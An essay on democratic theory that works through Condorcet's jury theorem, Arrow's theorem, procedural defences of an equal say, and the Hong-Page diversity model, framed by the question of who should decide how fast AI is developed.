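# Do popular decisions turn out better? The Condorcet jury theorem, Arrow's theorem and public control of transformative technology

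## What it means for a popular decision to be a good one

Political theorists and economists have argued since the eighteenth century over whether a decision turns out better when many people make it. Two mathematical results dominate the argument. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, gives conditions under which a large majority will almost certainly be right. Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, has persuaded many readers that there is no coherent "will of the people" for a government to carry out. The question is now urgent because several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that may exceed human abilities. People disagree about who should decide how fast these companies go, or whether they go ahead at all, and one proposal is that the public should decide.

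People give that answer for different reasons. In a television interview that aired in November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). Cooper was asking who has the right to decide, and that question would remain even if the two men made excellent decisions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore raises the same issue in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, where she objects that experts treat the public as a population to protect or an audience to mobilise. She also argues from quality, claiming that public input can make an AI model better. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) makes the opposing case, also mainly on grounds of quality. It argues that voters are fearful and cannot see far ahead, so a society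 that voted on every advance would stop advancing. Someone could accept that prediction and still question whether unelected executives have the right to decide.

As of late 2026, many Americans want a say in AI's future, but few treat it as a priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide AI's future, yet ranked AI last of 13 issues. The pollsters' client was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician at odds with the AI industry. In a later poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, but that result doesn't show who they think should set the pace (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Campaigners have proposed citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear evidence,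 deliberate and make recommendations. The principles that King Charles presented in December instead came out of talks with the companies and were not meant as a system of regulation, according to *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

### Options, rankings and voting rules

A much smaller decision is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A village council of three has to settle what to do about a river. The options are a road bridge, a footbridge and no bridge, and each member has a ranking of them, from best to worst:

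- Ana: road bridge, footbridge, no bridge
- Boris: footbridge, no bridge, road bridge
- Clara: no bridge, footbridge, road bridge

The profile is the full list of everyone's rankings. A voting rule is a procedure that turns individual votes or rankings into a collective choice. The most familiar is majority rule, which picks whichever of two options more voters prefer. Here, Boris and Clara prefer the footbridge to the road bridge, and Ana and Boris prefer it to no bridge, so it wins each comparison by two votes to one. If the council compares the options in pairs, it therefore builds a footbridge.

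Other rules can produce different results from the same profile. If the council counts only first choices, the result is a three-way tie. If any change needs unanimous consent, no bridge is built, because Clara prefers no bridge to either bridge. If the council leaves the decision to Ana, an engineer, she builds the road bridge. Voting theorists therefore distinguish the profile from the rule, and saying that "the people have chosen" always means that they have chosen under a particular rule.

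A popular decision also depends on which options people are given, and that can matter more than the rule for choosing among them. The journalist Garrison Lovely's main complaint in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* is that AI companies that consult the public ask how people would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. He argues that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build it. Lazar and Pascal also raise this question in *AGI and Democracy*, where they ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every domain.

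### Three meanings of a better outcome

The claim that more participation improves outcomes can mean at least three things, and defenders of democracy do not always say which they mean.

To call a popular decision good may be to make a claim about correctness. Suppose the council has to judge whether the riverbank will bear the weight of a road bridge. The right answer doesn't depend on what the members think, and the claim is that three members, or three hundred villagers, will get it right more often than one person would. Jury theorems, which describe how likely a group vote is to be correct given how reliable its members are, address only this claim.

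The claim that a popular decision is good may be about fit, meaning that the result suits what people want. The footbridge seems to fit this council better than the road bridge because two of the three members prefer it, regardless of how strong the riverbank is. Wider participation could improve fit because Ana, deciding alone, may not know or care what Boris and Clara want.

Calling a popular decision good may also be a claim about measured results such as health, income or safety. Ten years later, a researcher could count the journeys, drownings and earnings on both banks and compare them with those in similar villages where a mayor had decided alone. These results can improve even where voters are poor judges of fact. A mayor who fears losing office may maintain the bridge better than one who doesn't, and this only requires the villagers to notice if it collapses.

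One of these claims can easily be true while the others are false. A council can be right about the riverbank and still build a bridge that nobody wanted, or give the majority exactly what it wanted and leave the village poorer. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating them as the same claim.

### Which claims need an independent standard

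An independent standard is a way to test whether a decision was good without referring to how it was made. The correctness claim needs one, because if "correct" just meant "what the majority chose", majorities would always be right by definition and there would be nothing to prove. In *Jury Theorems*, a survey of the mathematics, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that one alternative really is correct, or better, independently of the voters.

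The assumption is harmless for a riverbank, but some people reject it outright in politics. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite critics, among them the economist Duncan Black, who think that political choices often have no truth to track because they depend on values or preferences. Dietrich and Spiekermann themselves think it depends on the question. If British voters are asked whether they *prefer* the United Kingdom to stay in the European Union, the vote collects preferences, but if they are asked whether membership is *better*, or *better for the UK*, it seems to collect judgments that could be true or false, and those are two different judgments. The question at the 2016 referendum was whether the country *should* remain or leave, and whether there is a fact about that depends on how one reads "should" and on one's views about the status of moral claims. Dietrich and Spiekermann also mention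 an intermediate view, on which there is a fact, but only relative to the group.

Most large decisions involve both facts and values. How fast to develop AI depends partly on facts, such as whether the safeguards on a given system will hold, and partly on how much danger people will accept for how much benefit. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do it safely and "strong public buy-in". This leaves the factual part to scientists and asks the public only for acceptance. Epistemic democracy, the view that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach correct or better decisions, goes further by crediting ordinary people with some skill at getting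 answers right.

Judging fit requires no truth beyond what people want, but someone still has to add up those wants. To say that the footbridge fits the council's preferences best, one has to combine three conflicting rankings, and any method for doing that is a voting rule. If the council decides by majority and then scores the decision by how many members prefer it, the decision is guaranteed to pass. A stricter test might measure how strongly each person feels. Clara, whose house stands where the footbridge would land, may feel more strongly than the other two together, but rankings alone would not show this.

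Measured results, such as the number of drownings at a bridge, can be used to judge a decision without considering who made it. But someone has to choose which results to measure and how to weigh them, and the villagers may disagree about this as much as they did about the bridge. The researcher also needs to know what would have happened under the other procedure, which is hard to estimate because the villages that let everyone vote may have been richer or better run to begin with.

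### The view that people have a right to an equal say

All of this assumes that democracy should be judged by its results. An outcome-based justification supports popular decisions only to the extent that they turn out well. A procedural justification rests on the fairness of the method, and its defenders hold that people have a right to an equal say even when someone else would have chosen better.

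The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave one influential version in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Waldron observes that people who must live under common rules disagree, sincerely and persistently, about what justice requires, but still need a decision. He argues that majority voting respects each of them because it gives each person's opinion as much weight as it can have while everyone else's has the same. On this view, recommending a procedure because it yields just results is not much use, since people disagree about which results are just. Anyone who says that judges or experts decide better is relying on a standard that the other side rejects.

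In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases the case for an equal say on people's interests. Everyone has a stake in the shape of the society they share, and everyone is prone to mistake what suits them for what is good for all. Even a well-meaning ruling group will therefore lean towards its own concerns, and the people it rules will have reason to think that their interests count for less. Christiano argues that justice requires treating people as equals in a way that they can see for themselves, and that when people disagree, this means giving them an equal share in making the decision. The same principle limits what a majority may do, because a majority that took the vote away from a minority would destroy the equality that gave it authority.

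The standard objection to purely procedural views is that if fairness is all that matters, the council could choose between the two bridges by tossing a coin, since no member would have more influence than any other. Hardly anyone thinks this is as good as voting. A proceduralist can answer that a vote, unlike a coin toss, responds to what people think. That is a fair answer, but it raises the question of why a decision should respond to people's opinions if those opinions are no better than chance as a guide to what to do.

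In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund takes a position between the outcome-based and procedural views. He argues that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that does better than a random choice and that all reasonable people could accept, even if a more accurate procedure is available. Some people surely know more than others, but that doesn't entitle them to rule, because reasonable people can dispute any proposed list of experts. Estlund therefore judges decisions by a standard independent of the vote, as the outcome-based view does, but holds that a decision still has authority when it is wrong by that standard.

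Suppose researchers showed that panels of engineers choose better bridges than villages do. Someone who valued democracy only for its results would have to let the engineers choose. Waldron would not, and would probably ask who had decided what counts as a better bridge. Estlund would not either, as long as villages still did better than chance and reasonable people could object to the choice of panel, but he would have to give way if villages did worse than chance. The same reasoning applies to the dispute over AI. If Townhall's prediction about fearful voters proved correct, it would weaken the claim that the public decides well, but it would barely affect Cooper's question about who elected whom. Nor would evidence that crowds judge well show that anyone has a right to vote. Such evidence can show how much an equal say improves or worsens decisions, which is worth knowing even for someone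 who would accept much worse decisions to keep it.

### From Rousseau to Arrow

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already combined the two kinds of justification in *The Social Contract* (1762). He distinguished the general will, which aims at the common good, from the sum of private wishes. On his account, a citizen who votes on a law gives an opinion on whether it agrees with the general will, not on whether he likes it, and a citizen in the minority learns that he was mistaken. Rousseau required that the people have adequate information and that each citizen form his own opinion instead of following a faction, conditions his critics sometimes overlook.

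Rousseau had no argument that majorities are in fact the better judges. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, supplied one in his *Essai* of 1785 on applying probability to majority decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit him with the first jury theorem, which assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being correct and that these chances are independent of one another. The same book also identifies a problem for majority rule, now called the voting paradox. If Clara had kept "no bridge" at the top of her ranking but put the road bridge above the footbridge, the council would have preferred the road bridge to the footbridge, the footbridge to no bridge, and no bridge to the road bridge, each time by two votes to one. Every option would then lose to some other, and it would be hard to say what the council wanted.

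Few people built on either result until the middle of the twentieth century. Black, who studied how committees vote, did much to revive interest in Condorcet with a 1958 book, although he thought it made little sense to call a voter's opinion correct. The American economist Kenneth Arrow had already asked, in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), whether any voting rule could avoid the kind of problem Condorcet had found. He proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking meets a short list of conditions that each look mild. In 1982 the political scientist William Riker argued that Arrow's result makes talk of a popular will close to meaningless.

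Joshua Cohen named the modern outcome-based view in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986), a reply to Riker. Arrow and Riker had treated votes as preferences to be added up. Cohen proposed treating them as statements of belief about which policy is right, to be checked against a standard that does not depend on the vote. A divided electorate is then like witnesses who disagree about what happened, and it makes sense to ask how likely the majority is to be right.

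## The case that large majorities find the right answer

Cohen compared a divided electorate to witnesses who disagree. Condorcet's jury theorem gives the exact probability that the larger side is right for one simple kind of group. The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and the number of voters, n, is odd, so there are no ties. Every voter has the same probability p of picking the correct option, called competence, and p is above one half. The voters are also independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, one voter's error makes another's no more likely. Condorcet concluded that the majority in such a group is more likely to be correct when the group is larger, and that this probability tends to 1 as the group grows. According to Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, the political scientist Bernard Grofman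 later gave the result its present name.

The jury theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and it is safest to read this as holding whichever option is correct. In a court where 80% of defendants are guilty, a juror who always votes to convict is right 80% of the time. But twelve such jurors would be right no more often than one, and they would convict every innocent defendant.

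### Working out the probability

Suppose three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. A majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than one voter alone.

For n voters, the same reasoning gives the binomial formula:

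P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of correct votes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. The table gives the result for three levels of competence.

| Number of voters | p = 0.49 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.753 |
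| 101 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.979 |
| 1,001 | 0.263 | 0.737 | above 0.999 |
| 10,001 | 0.023 | 0.977 | above 0.999 |

At p = 0.6, about a hundred voters are enough to make the majority nearly certain to be right. At p = 0.51, it takes about ten thousand. If p is 0.49, ten thousand voters are almost sure to choose the wrong option. Whether a large majority is likely to be right therefore depends on whether p is above or below one half, but nobody could tell a 49% judge from a 51% judge by watching a few decisions.

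### Why larger groups do better

The law of large numbers explains why the majority in a very large group is nearly certain to be right, just as it explains why the share of heads settles near one half when someone keeps tossing a fair coin. If every voter is right with probability 0.51, the share of correct votes settles near 51%, and any share above 50% is enough to win. In smaller groups, luck can still decide the result. Among 1,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is only about 10 above the halfway mark, while the actual number typically differs from the expected one by about 16. Among 10,001 voters, the expected lead is about 100 and the typical difference is about 50. The lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, but the typical difference grows only with the square root of that number, so luck matters less as the group gets larger.

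It is harder to prove that reliability rises with each increase in group size. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the proof uses a recursive formula, which gives a group's reliability in terms of a smaller group's. The proof adds voters two at a time. Two newcomers can change the result only if the existing voters are split by a single vote and both newcomers join the losing side.

Start with one voter at p = 0.6. The newcomers rescue a wrong decision if the first voter is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. They spoil a right decision if the first voter is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference is 0.048, which takes the group from 0.6 to 0.648. In general, when a group grows from 2m + 1 voters to 2m + 3, the gain is

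(2p − 1) × C(2m + 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹

Rescues are p/(1 − p) times as likely as spoiled decisions, so the gain is positive whenever p is above one half. The gain shrinks as the group grows, because large groups rarely split by a single vote.

### What a vote count shows

An observer can also use the votes to estimate which option is right. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, imagines 100 people who are each right 60% of the time and who split 55 to 45. This split is about 58 times more likely if the 55 are right than if the 45 are. If both options seemed equally likely to be correct before the vote, the majority has a 98% chance of being right. Young adds that, when all voters are equally competent, simple majority is at least as likely as any other rule to pick the correct option of two.

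This reasoning is easy to get wrong. Suppose twelve jurors, each right 60% of the time, all vote to convict. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the defendant is innocent is about one in 130. Young puts it at less than one in fifty thousand, but that is the chance that twelve such jurors would all convict an innocent defendant.

In a large electorate, the share of correct votes should be very close to the voters' average competence. Goodin and Estlund (2004) point out that a 60–40 result therefore implies an average competence of either 0.6 or 0.4. If a referendum with millions of voters ends 52 to 48, an observer who trusts the theorem should conclude that the majority is almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. The observer can't tell which from the count alone, and needs some other reason to think that voters do better than chance.

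### When some voters are better judges than others

Much of Condorcet's result survives without his false assumption that everyone is equally competent. For very large groups, average competence only needs to stay above one half by some fixed amount. Dietrich and Spiekermann trace results of this kind to work that includes two 1989 papers, one by Philip Boland and one by Guillermo Owen, Grofman and Scott Feld. Many individual voters can be worse than chance. Suppose 601 voters are right 70% of the time and the other 400 only 30% of the time. Average competence is 0.54, and the majority is right with a probability of about 0.997, provided all their errors are independent.

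But average competence must not get too close to 0.5. If each new voter is less competent than the last and competence falls towards 0.5 fast enough, the majority's reliability can fall towards 0.5 too, even though every voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

Condorcet's result also says that each enlargement of the group helps, but this need not be true when some voters are better judges than others. Young describes a central bank committee in which two members have been right 90% of the time about the effect of interest rates on inflation, and three have been right 60% of the time. If all five have equal votes, the majority is right with probability 0.877, which is well above the members' average of 0.72 but below the 0.9 that either of the two best members would achieve alone. Young's remedy is to give the better judges more votes, which would be a different kind of democracy, or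 perhaps less than a democracy.

Defenders of large electorates can answer this problem while keeping votes equal. The problem arises because the committee starts with its best judges and then adds worse ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that larger groups are again more reliable if the organisers draw each group at random from a pool of people who are all better than chance. A random draw is a fair model of cases where nobody knows who the best judges are.

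### More than two options

Many political choices have more than two options, and a voter who faces five may well pick the right one less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that a large electorate can still choose correctly by plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. They assume that people vote independently and with the same probabilities, and that each is more likely to vote for the correct option than for any particular wrong one. The correct option is then the most likely winner, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

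Suppose each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.3. In a large electorate, most voters are wrong, but the correct option still wins with about 40% of the vote because the wrong votes split between the other two. With only 51 voters, it wins outright about two-thirds of the time. If errors are evenly spread, voters in a large electorate only need to do better than picking at random, which with five options means being right more than 20% of the time.

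Convergence can be very slow. When the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option still wins less than half the time with 1,001 voters. List and Goodin reply that a city has enough voters even for cases like this. A more serious difficulty is that many voters may make the same error, which does more harm than errors scattered across many options. If 40% of voters tend to pick the right answer and 45% tend to pick the same wrong one, a larger electorate is more likely to choose the wrong one.

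List and Goodin also compared voting rules and concluded that the choice among them hardly affects accuracy, but their figures show that it can matter more in small groups. With 51 voters and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, plurality voting selects the correct option with probability 0.666. A rule that repeatedly eliminates the option ranked last by the most voters, until one is left, selects it with probability 0.775.

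Voters' competence also depends on how the options are divided up. This is Estlund's "disjunction problem". A road bridge, for example, could have one lane or two, with or without street lights. Villagers who can judge well between "road bridge" and "footbridge" may do badly if they must choose between one exact design and every alternative, because they will rarely believe that this design is best, even when it is. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept the point but think it matters only when one option is much more specific than the other.

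### Estimating a whole ranking

Plurality voting uses only each voter's first choice. Condorcet wanted to use complete rankings, treating each as an imperfect observation of a true ranking. He wrote so obscurely that few people understood this part of his work for two centuries. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that it contains a statistically sound method for finding the ranking most likely to be true.

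Young's later paper adapts an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters try to judge which of three policies reduces crime most for the money. They prefer more police to longer prison sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences to training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training to more police by 35 to 25. These majorities form a cycle, as in the voting paradox. But if votes are judgments about what works, at least one of the majorities must be mistaken, and we can ask which is most likely wrong.

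Young assumes that each voter gets any comparison between two options right with the same probability p, above one half, and that all judgments are independent. The ranking most likely to have produced the 180 pairwise votes is then the one that agrees with the most of them. "Sentences, training, police" agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104, and the runner-up, "police, sentences, training", agrees with 100. If p is 0.6, the first ranking is about five times as likely as the second to have produced these votes. With three options, choosing a ranking this way amounts to overruling the narrowest majority in the cycle, here the 33 to 27 vote for police over sentences.

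The most likely ranking does not always begin with the option most likely to be best. Condorcet gave an example with 81 voters in which Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, while Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Peter is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Paul wins under the Borda rule, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Condorcet thought it absurd to choose Paul. But if voters are barely better than chance, a one-vote lead is almost no evidence that Peter is better than Paul, and Paul's larger win over Jack is useful evidence. On Young's assumptions, Paul is slightly more likely to be the best candidate if voters get 51% of comparisons right, but Peter is more likely to be the best if they get 55% right.

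### From the theorem to a wide franchise

Goodin and Spiekermann's *An epistemic theory of democracy* is the most systematic attempt to turn these results into a defence of democracy. They reinterpret competence and independence so that jury theorems apply more widely, and ask which institutions make the most of a majority's ability to find the truth. According to a review by Democratic Audit, *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy by Robert E. Goodin and Kai Spiekermann* (2020), the book's central claim is that democracies tend to reach the right conclusions when voters are competent, independent and sincere.

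The case for including many people is partly arithmetical. If 51 people are each right 60% of the time, their majority will be right with probability 0.926, which beats one expert who is right 90% of the time. Excluding people who are better than chance throws away useful information, unless they are so much weaker than the others that giving them equal votes makes the group less accurate. Excluding the weaker people also requires knowing who they are, and Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that any visible sign of competence may mislead. Citizens without a degree may judge as well as graduates or better, so leaving them out could make the group worse.

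Still, a small panel of experts is harder to beat than a single expert. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right with probability 0.972. It takes about a hundred voters who are each right 60% of the time to do better. With five such experts, the probability rises to 0.991. If small expert panels were this good, a mass electorate could improve on them only slightly. The argument for a wide franchise therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can find such experts and whether experts' mistakes are independent.

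In *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, the philosopher James Hawthorne uses jury theorems to defend the claim that, at least sometimes, the purpose of a vote is to identify the policy that would best promote the public good. Young thinks the approach suits any group that agrees on its aim but not on the means, such as company directors choosing the chief executive who will bring the most profit.

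The theorem also has a version for voters who care only about themselves. Suppose each villager votes for whichever bridge he thinks would suit him, and is right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that, under plausible conditions, a large group is then likely to choose what the majority would really prefer. The theorem therefore bears on whether a decision fits what people want, as well as whether it is correct.

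All these arguments have premises that the mathematics cannot supply. Someone who uses the theorem to defend a large electorate has to assume that:

- one option is correct or better by an independent standard;
- that option is on the ballot, since voters cannot choose an answer nobody offers them;
- voters are all answering the same question and vote for what they believe, instead of voting strategically;
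- average competence is above one half or, with several options, voters favour the right one over each wrong one;
- their errors are independent, or nearly so;
- nobody can reliably pick out a smaller group that would do as well.

Dietrich and Spiekermann offer one general reason to expect competence. People who learned that they were usually wrong could become usually right by reversing every judgment, so systematic error should not last. This argument works for a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but it is less convincing for voters, who may never learn what would have happened under the policy they rejected.

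The independence assumption is the most problematic, because voters share evidence and news sources. *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) therefore drops the claim that huge crowds are infallible and proves from weaker premises that large crowds can err but still do better than small groups. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, where voters copy one another, the majority of a very large group is likewise more reliable than a single voter but never certain to be right.

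Not every epistemic democrat relies on the theorem. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund sees "fatal obstacles" to applying it to democracy at all. He doesn't need it, because he only has to show that democracy does better than a random choice. Showing that the many judge better than a well-chosen few requires proving much more.

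## The case that diverse groups solve problems better than experts

Jury theorems describe people voting between given options. A second argument for letting many people decide concerns the earlier search for good options. According to this argument, a group whose members think differently can find better solutions than a group of the ablest individuals, because able people often think alike and get stuck in the same places. Members don't need to judge independently, because they build on one another's ideas. The argument gives little support for group decisions once only two options remain. *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a 2024 conference draft by Landemore and Sakai, lists a 2015 paper by John Weymark as finding the underlying model irrelevant to such choices.

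The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page introduced the model in their 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

### How the model works

Suppose 2,000 possible bridge designs are arranged in a ring, each with a random value from 1 to 100, where higher is better. A problem solver, or agent, starts at one design and looks for a better one. Each agent has a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which are the only distances ahead it can look.

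Suppose an agent with the list 12, 4, 5 starts at design 100. It first checks design 112 and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks 4 places ahead of its current position, then 5, then 12 again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Agents with other lists stop at other designs. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible lists, and an agent's ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

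The agents in a group take turns. The first searches until it can't find a better design, then passes its best one to the second, which continues from there, and so on around the group. The group stops when no member can improve on the current design.

Hong and Page compared the ten best agents with ten random ones, and the random group did better. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the test with groups of nine on 1,000 rings in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The best agents scored 92.53 on average and the random agents 94.82, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. In slides from 2021, Page says that diverse groups almost always win "by a substantial margin". The margin here is about 2 points, but the maximum score is 100, so the random groups made up nearly a third of the best agents' shortfall.

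The best agents do worse together because they resemble one another. On one ring that Grim and colleagues describe, all nine of the best agents had both 12 and 4 in their lists, and the nine had only five different step lengths between them. Nine random agents would cover about eleven of the twelve possible step lengths on average. Diversity in this model means different ways of attacking a problem. It does not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age, as University of Michigan News noted in *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*.

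### What the theorem assumes

Hong and Page added a theorem, usually called "diversity trumps ability", to explain the simulation. With one correction, its conditions are:

- all agents agree on the value of every solution, one solution is best, and no two are equally good;
- no agent ever moves to a worse solution, and a second agent with the same method adds nothing to the first;
- no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point;
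- from any solution except the best, at least one agent can find an improvement;
- one agent has a higher average score than any other.

The supply of copies of each agent is also unlimited. The theorem is that, with probability 1, there are group sizes for which a random group beats an equally large group of the best agents picked from a bigger random draw.

A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, satisfies all these conditions. There are four solutions and three agents:

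| Starting solution | Value | Agent 1 moves to | Agent 2 moves to | Agent 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Agent 1 has the highest average, 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others, but it gets stuck at B, and so would a hundred copies of it. If Agent 2 moves from B to C, Agent 1 can then reach D, so the two together always find the best solution.

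### Landemore's argument for including everyone

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore used Hong and Page's theorem to defend democracy. If a country knew which problems it would face, it could perhaps pick a few people with the right mix of outlooks. But political problems are unpredictable, so nobody can say whose outlook will help. Landemore concludes that the "cheapest" way to secure enough diversity is to include everyone. She calls this extension of the theorem "numbers trump ability". Where including everyone would make the group too large, she recommends choosing members by lottery.

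Many of the people Landemore would include know little about policy. She argues that discussion filters out bad suggestions, so one more uninformed person may slow the group down but won't spoil the result. In a later exchange with the philosopher Jason Brennan, she adds that a group that excludes some people will eventually face a problem it needs them to solve. Even if this is unlikely in any given year, the harm could be huge.

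The theorem does not support her claim about filtering, because it assumes from the start that filtering is perfect, meaning that no agent ever accepts a worse solution.

### Whether the theorem proves anything

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, showed that the published theorem was false because Hong and Page had forgotten to rule out ties. If two solutions are equally good, agents can move back and forth between them without improving anything. Page replied in 2015 that her counterexample broke a condition stated in his book, but Romaniega points out that the book's wording doesn't exclude ties either. The error is minor, since ruling out ties repairs the theorem.

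Thompson's more serious charge is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Suppose there are six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every agent at least once. The best fifty agents from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of the same agent, which by assumption do no better than a single copy. The theorem therefore compares the whole population with one agent, after assuming that the population always succeeds and the agent sometimes fails.

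Landemore and Sakai reply that every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, and that this one can still surprise people who trust experts. That fairly answers the charge that the theorem is trivial, but a bigger problem is applying it to real people. Hong and Page ask whether an organisation should hire the 20 applicants who scored just below the top one on a test, or 20 chosen at random from a pool of 1,000. High-scoring applicants are different people who can divide up the work, whereas ten copies of one algorithm, in Thompson's example, would paint the same wall of a house ten times. The theorem doesn't establish anything about real applicants, even though Page once wrote that its truth was no more open to dispute than 1 + 1 = 2.

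In his 2015 reply, Page claimed only that he and Hong had found sufficient conditions for diverse groups to outperform experts, and that nobody could prove that they always do. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) still presents the theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems.

Some of the criticism is also overstated. In Romaniega's four-solution example, Agents 2 and 3 together can get from A or B to C, which gives them an average of 0.81 against 0.75 for Agent 1, the best individual agent. Romaniega is therefore wrong to claim that no group can outperform Agent 1 without including it. Two weaker agents beating the best one without its help is the effect Hong and Page were trying to describe.

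The simulation is better evidence than the theorem because its groups contain different agents instead of copies. The theorem doesn't explain the simulation's results, because the simulation's set-up usually breaks the theorem's conditions. Thompson notes that every agent gets stuck at the second-best design unless the best one is within reach. In the version she ran, with 2,000 designs and steps of up to 20, the best design is out of reach about 99% of the time.

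### Randomness or diversity

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but thinks Hong and Page misread it. She argues that it shows only that random choices can improve an algorithm, which computer scientists have long known. To test the idea, she built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the typical random group.

Later work largely answers this objection. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though agents with those lists can take exactly the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead counted how many of the available step lengths a group's members had between them. When they built groups to cover as many as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. A group benefits from the range of its members' methods, and random selection is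 just one way to get that range. Grim and colleagues also cite a 2017 reply by Daniel Kuehn, which they read as showing that Thompson's remaining points do little to undermine the way political theorists use the result.

### When expertise wins

Grim and colleagues raise a different objection, which I find more damaging to the political argument than Thompson's. On Hong and Page's rings, knowing the value of one design doesn't help predict the value of the next, and the agents who do best on one ring have no advantage on another, so their success was luck. Someone who judged the fuel economy of this year's cars well, but did no better than anyone else on next year's, would hardly count as an expert.

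Grim and colleagues smoothed the rings to make room for real expertise. They gave random values to only some of the designs and filled in the rest along straight lines between them, so that neighbouring designs had similar values. Agents who did well on one smooth ring then tended to do well on others. Once the random values were more than about four places apart on average, the nine best agents beat the nine random ones, though their lead was tiny, at 0.760 to 0.756 in one case. But random groups regained the advantage when agents could use a wider range of steps. With random values eight places apart, this happened once steps of up to 24 were available.

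Landemore now accepts much of this. She and Sakai searched 2,662 publications that cite Hong and Page's work, found six that closely re-examined the model, and added four more by hand. They conclude that diverse groups do better on unpredictable problems and experts do better on predictable ones, while mixed groups are often best in between. In one of the ten studies, when all members searched at the same time instead of in relay, the best groups for more predictable problems were about half experts.

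Applying this to politics requires knowing which problems are predictable. Landemore and Sakai use an index based on how often newspapers mention uncertainty alongside each policy area to assign health care to citizens and monetary policy to experts. They acknowledge that treating this index as a measure of predictability is crude. Newspapers may mention uncertainty because an election is close, which has no bearing on whether a health economist's skill carries over from one reform to the next.

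Several of the ten studies also share authors and use variants of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated two versions of Hong and Page's model and concluded that neither gives reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. But Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, thinks critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

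Even if diversity helps, it doesn't have to come from including more people. Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, place Hong and Page's model in a wider family of models in which groups do better if they keep several solutions under consideration for longer. According to Landemore and Sakai, a group can also do this by limiting how much its members communicate. A panel of experts who work separately before sharing their findings might gain some of the same benefit.

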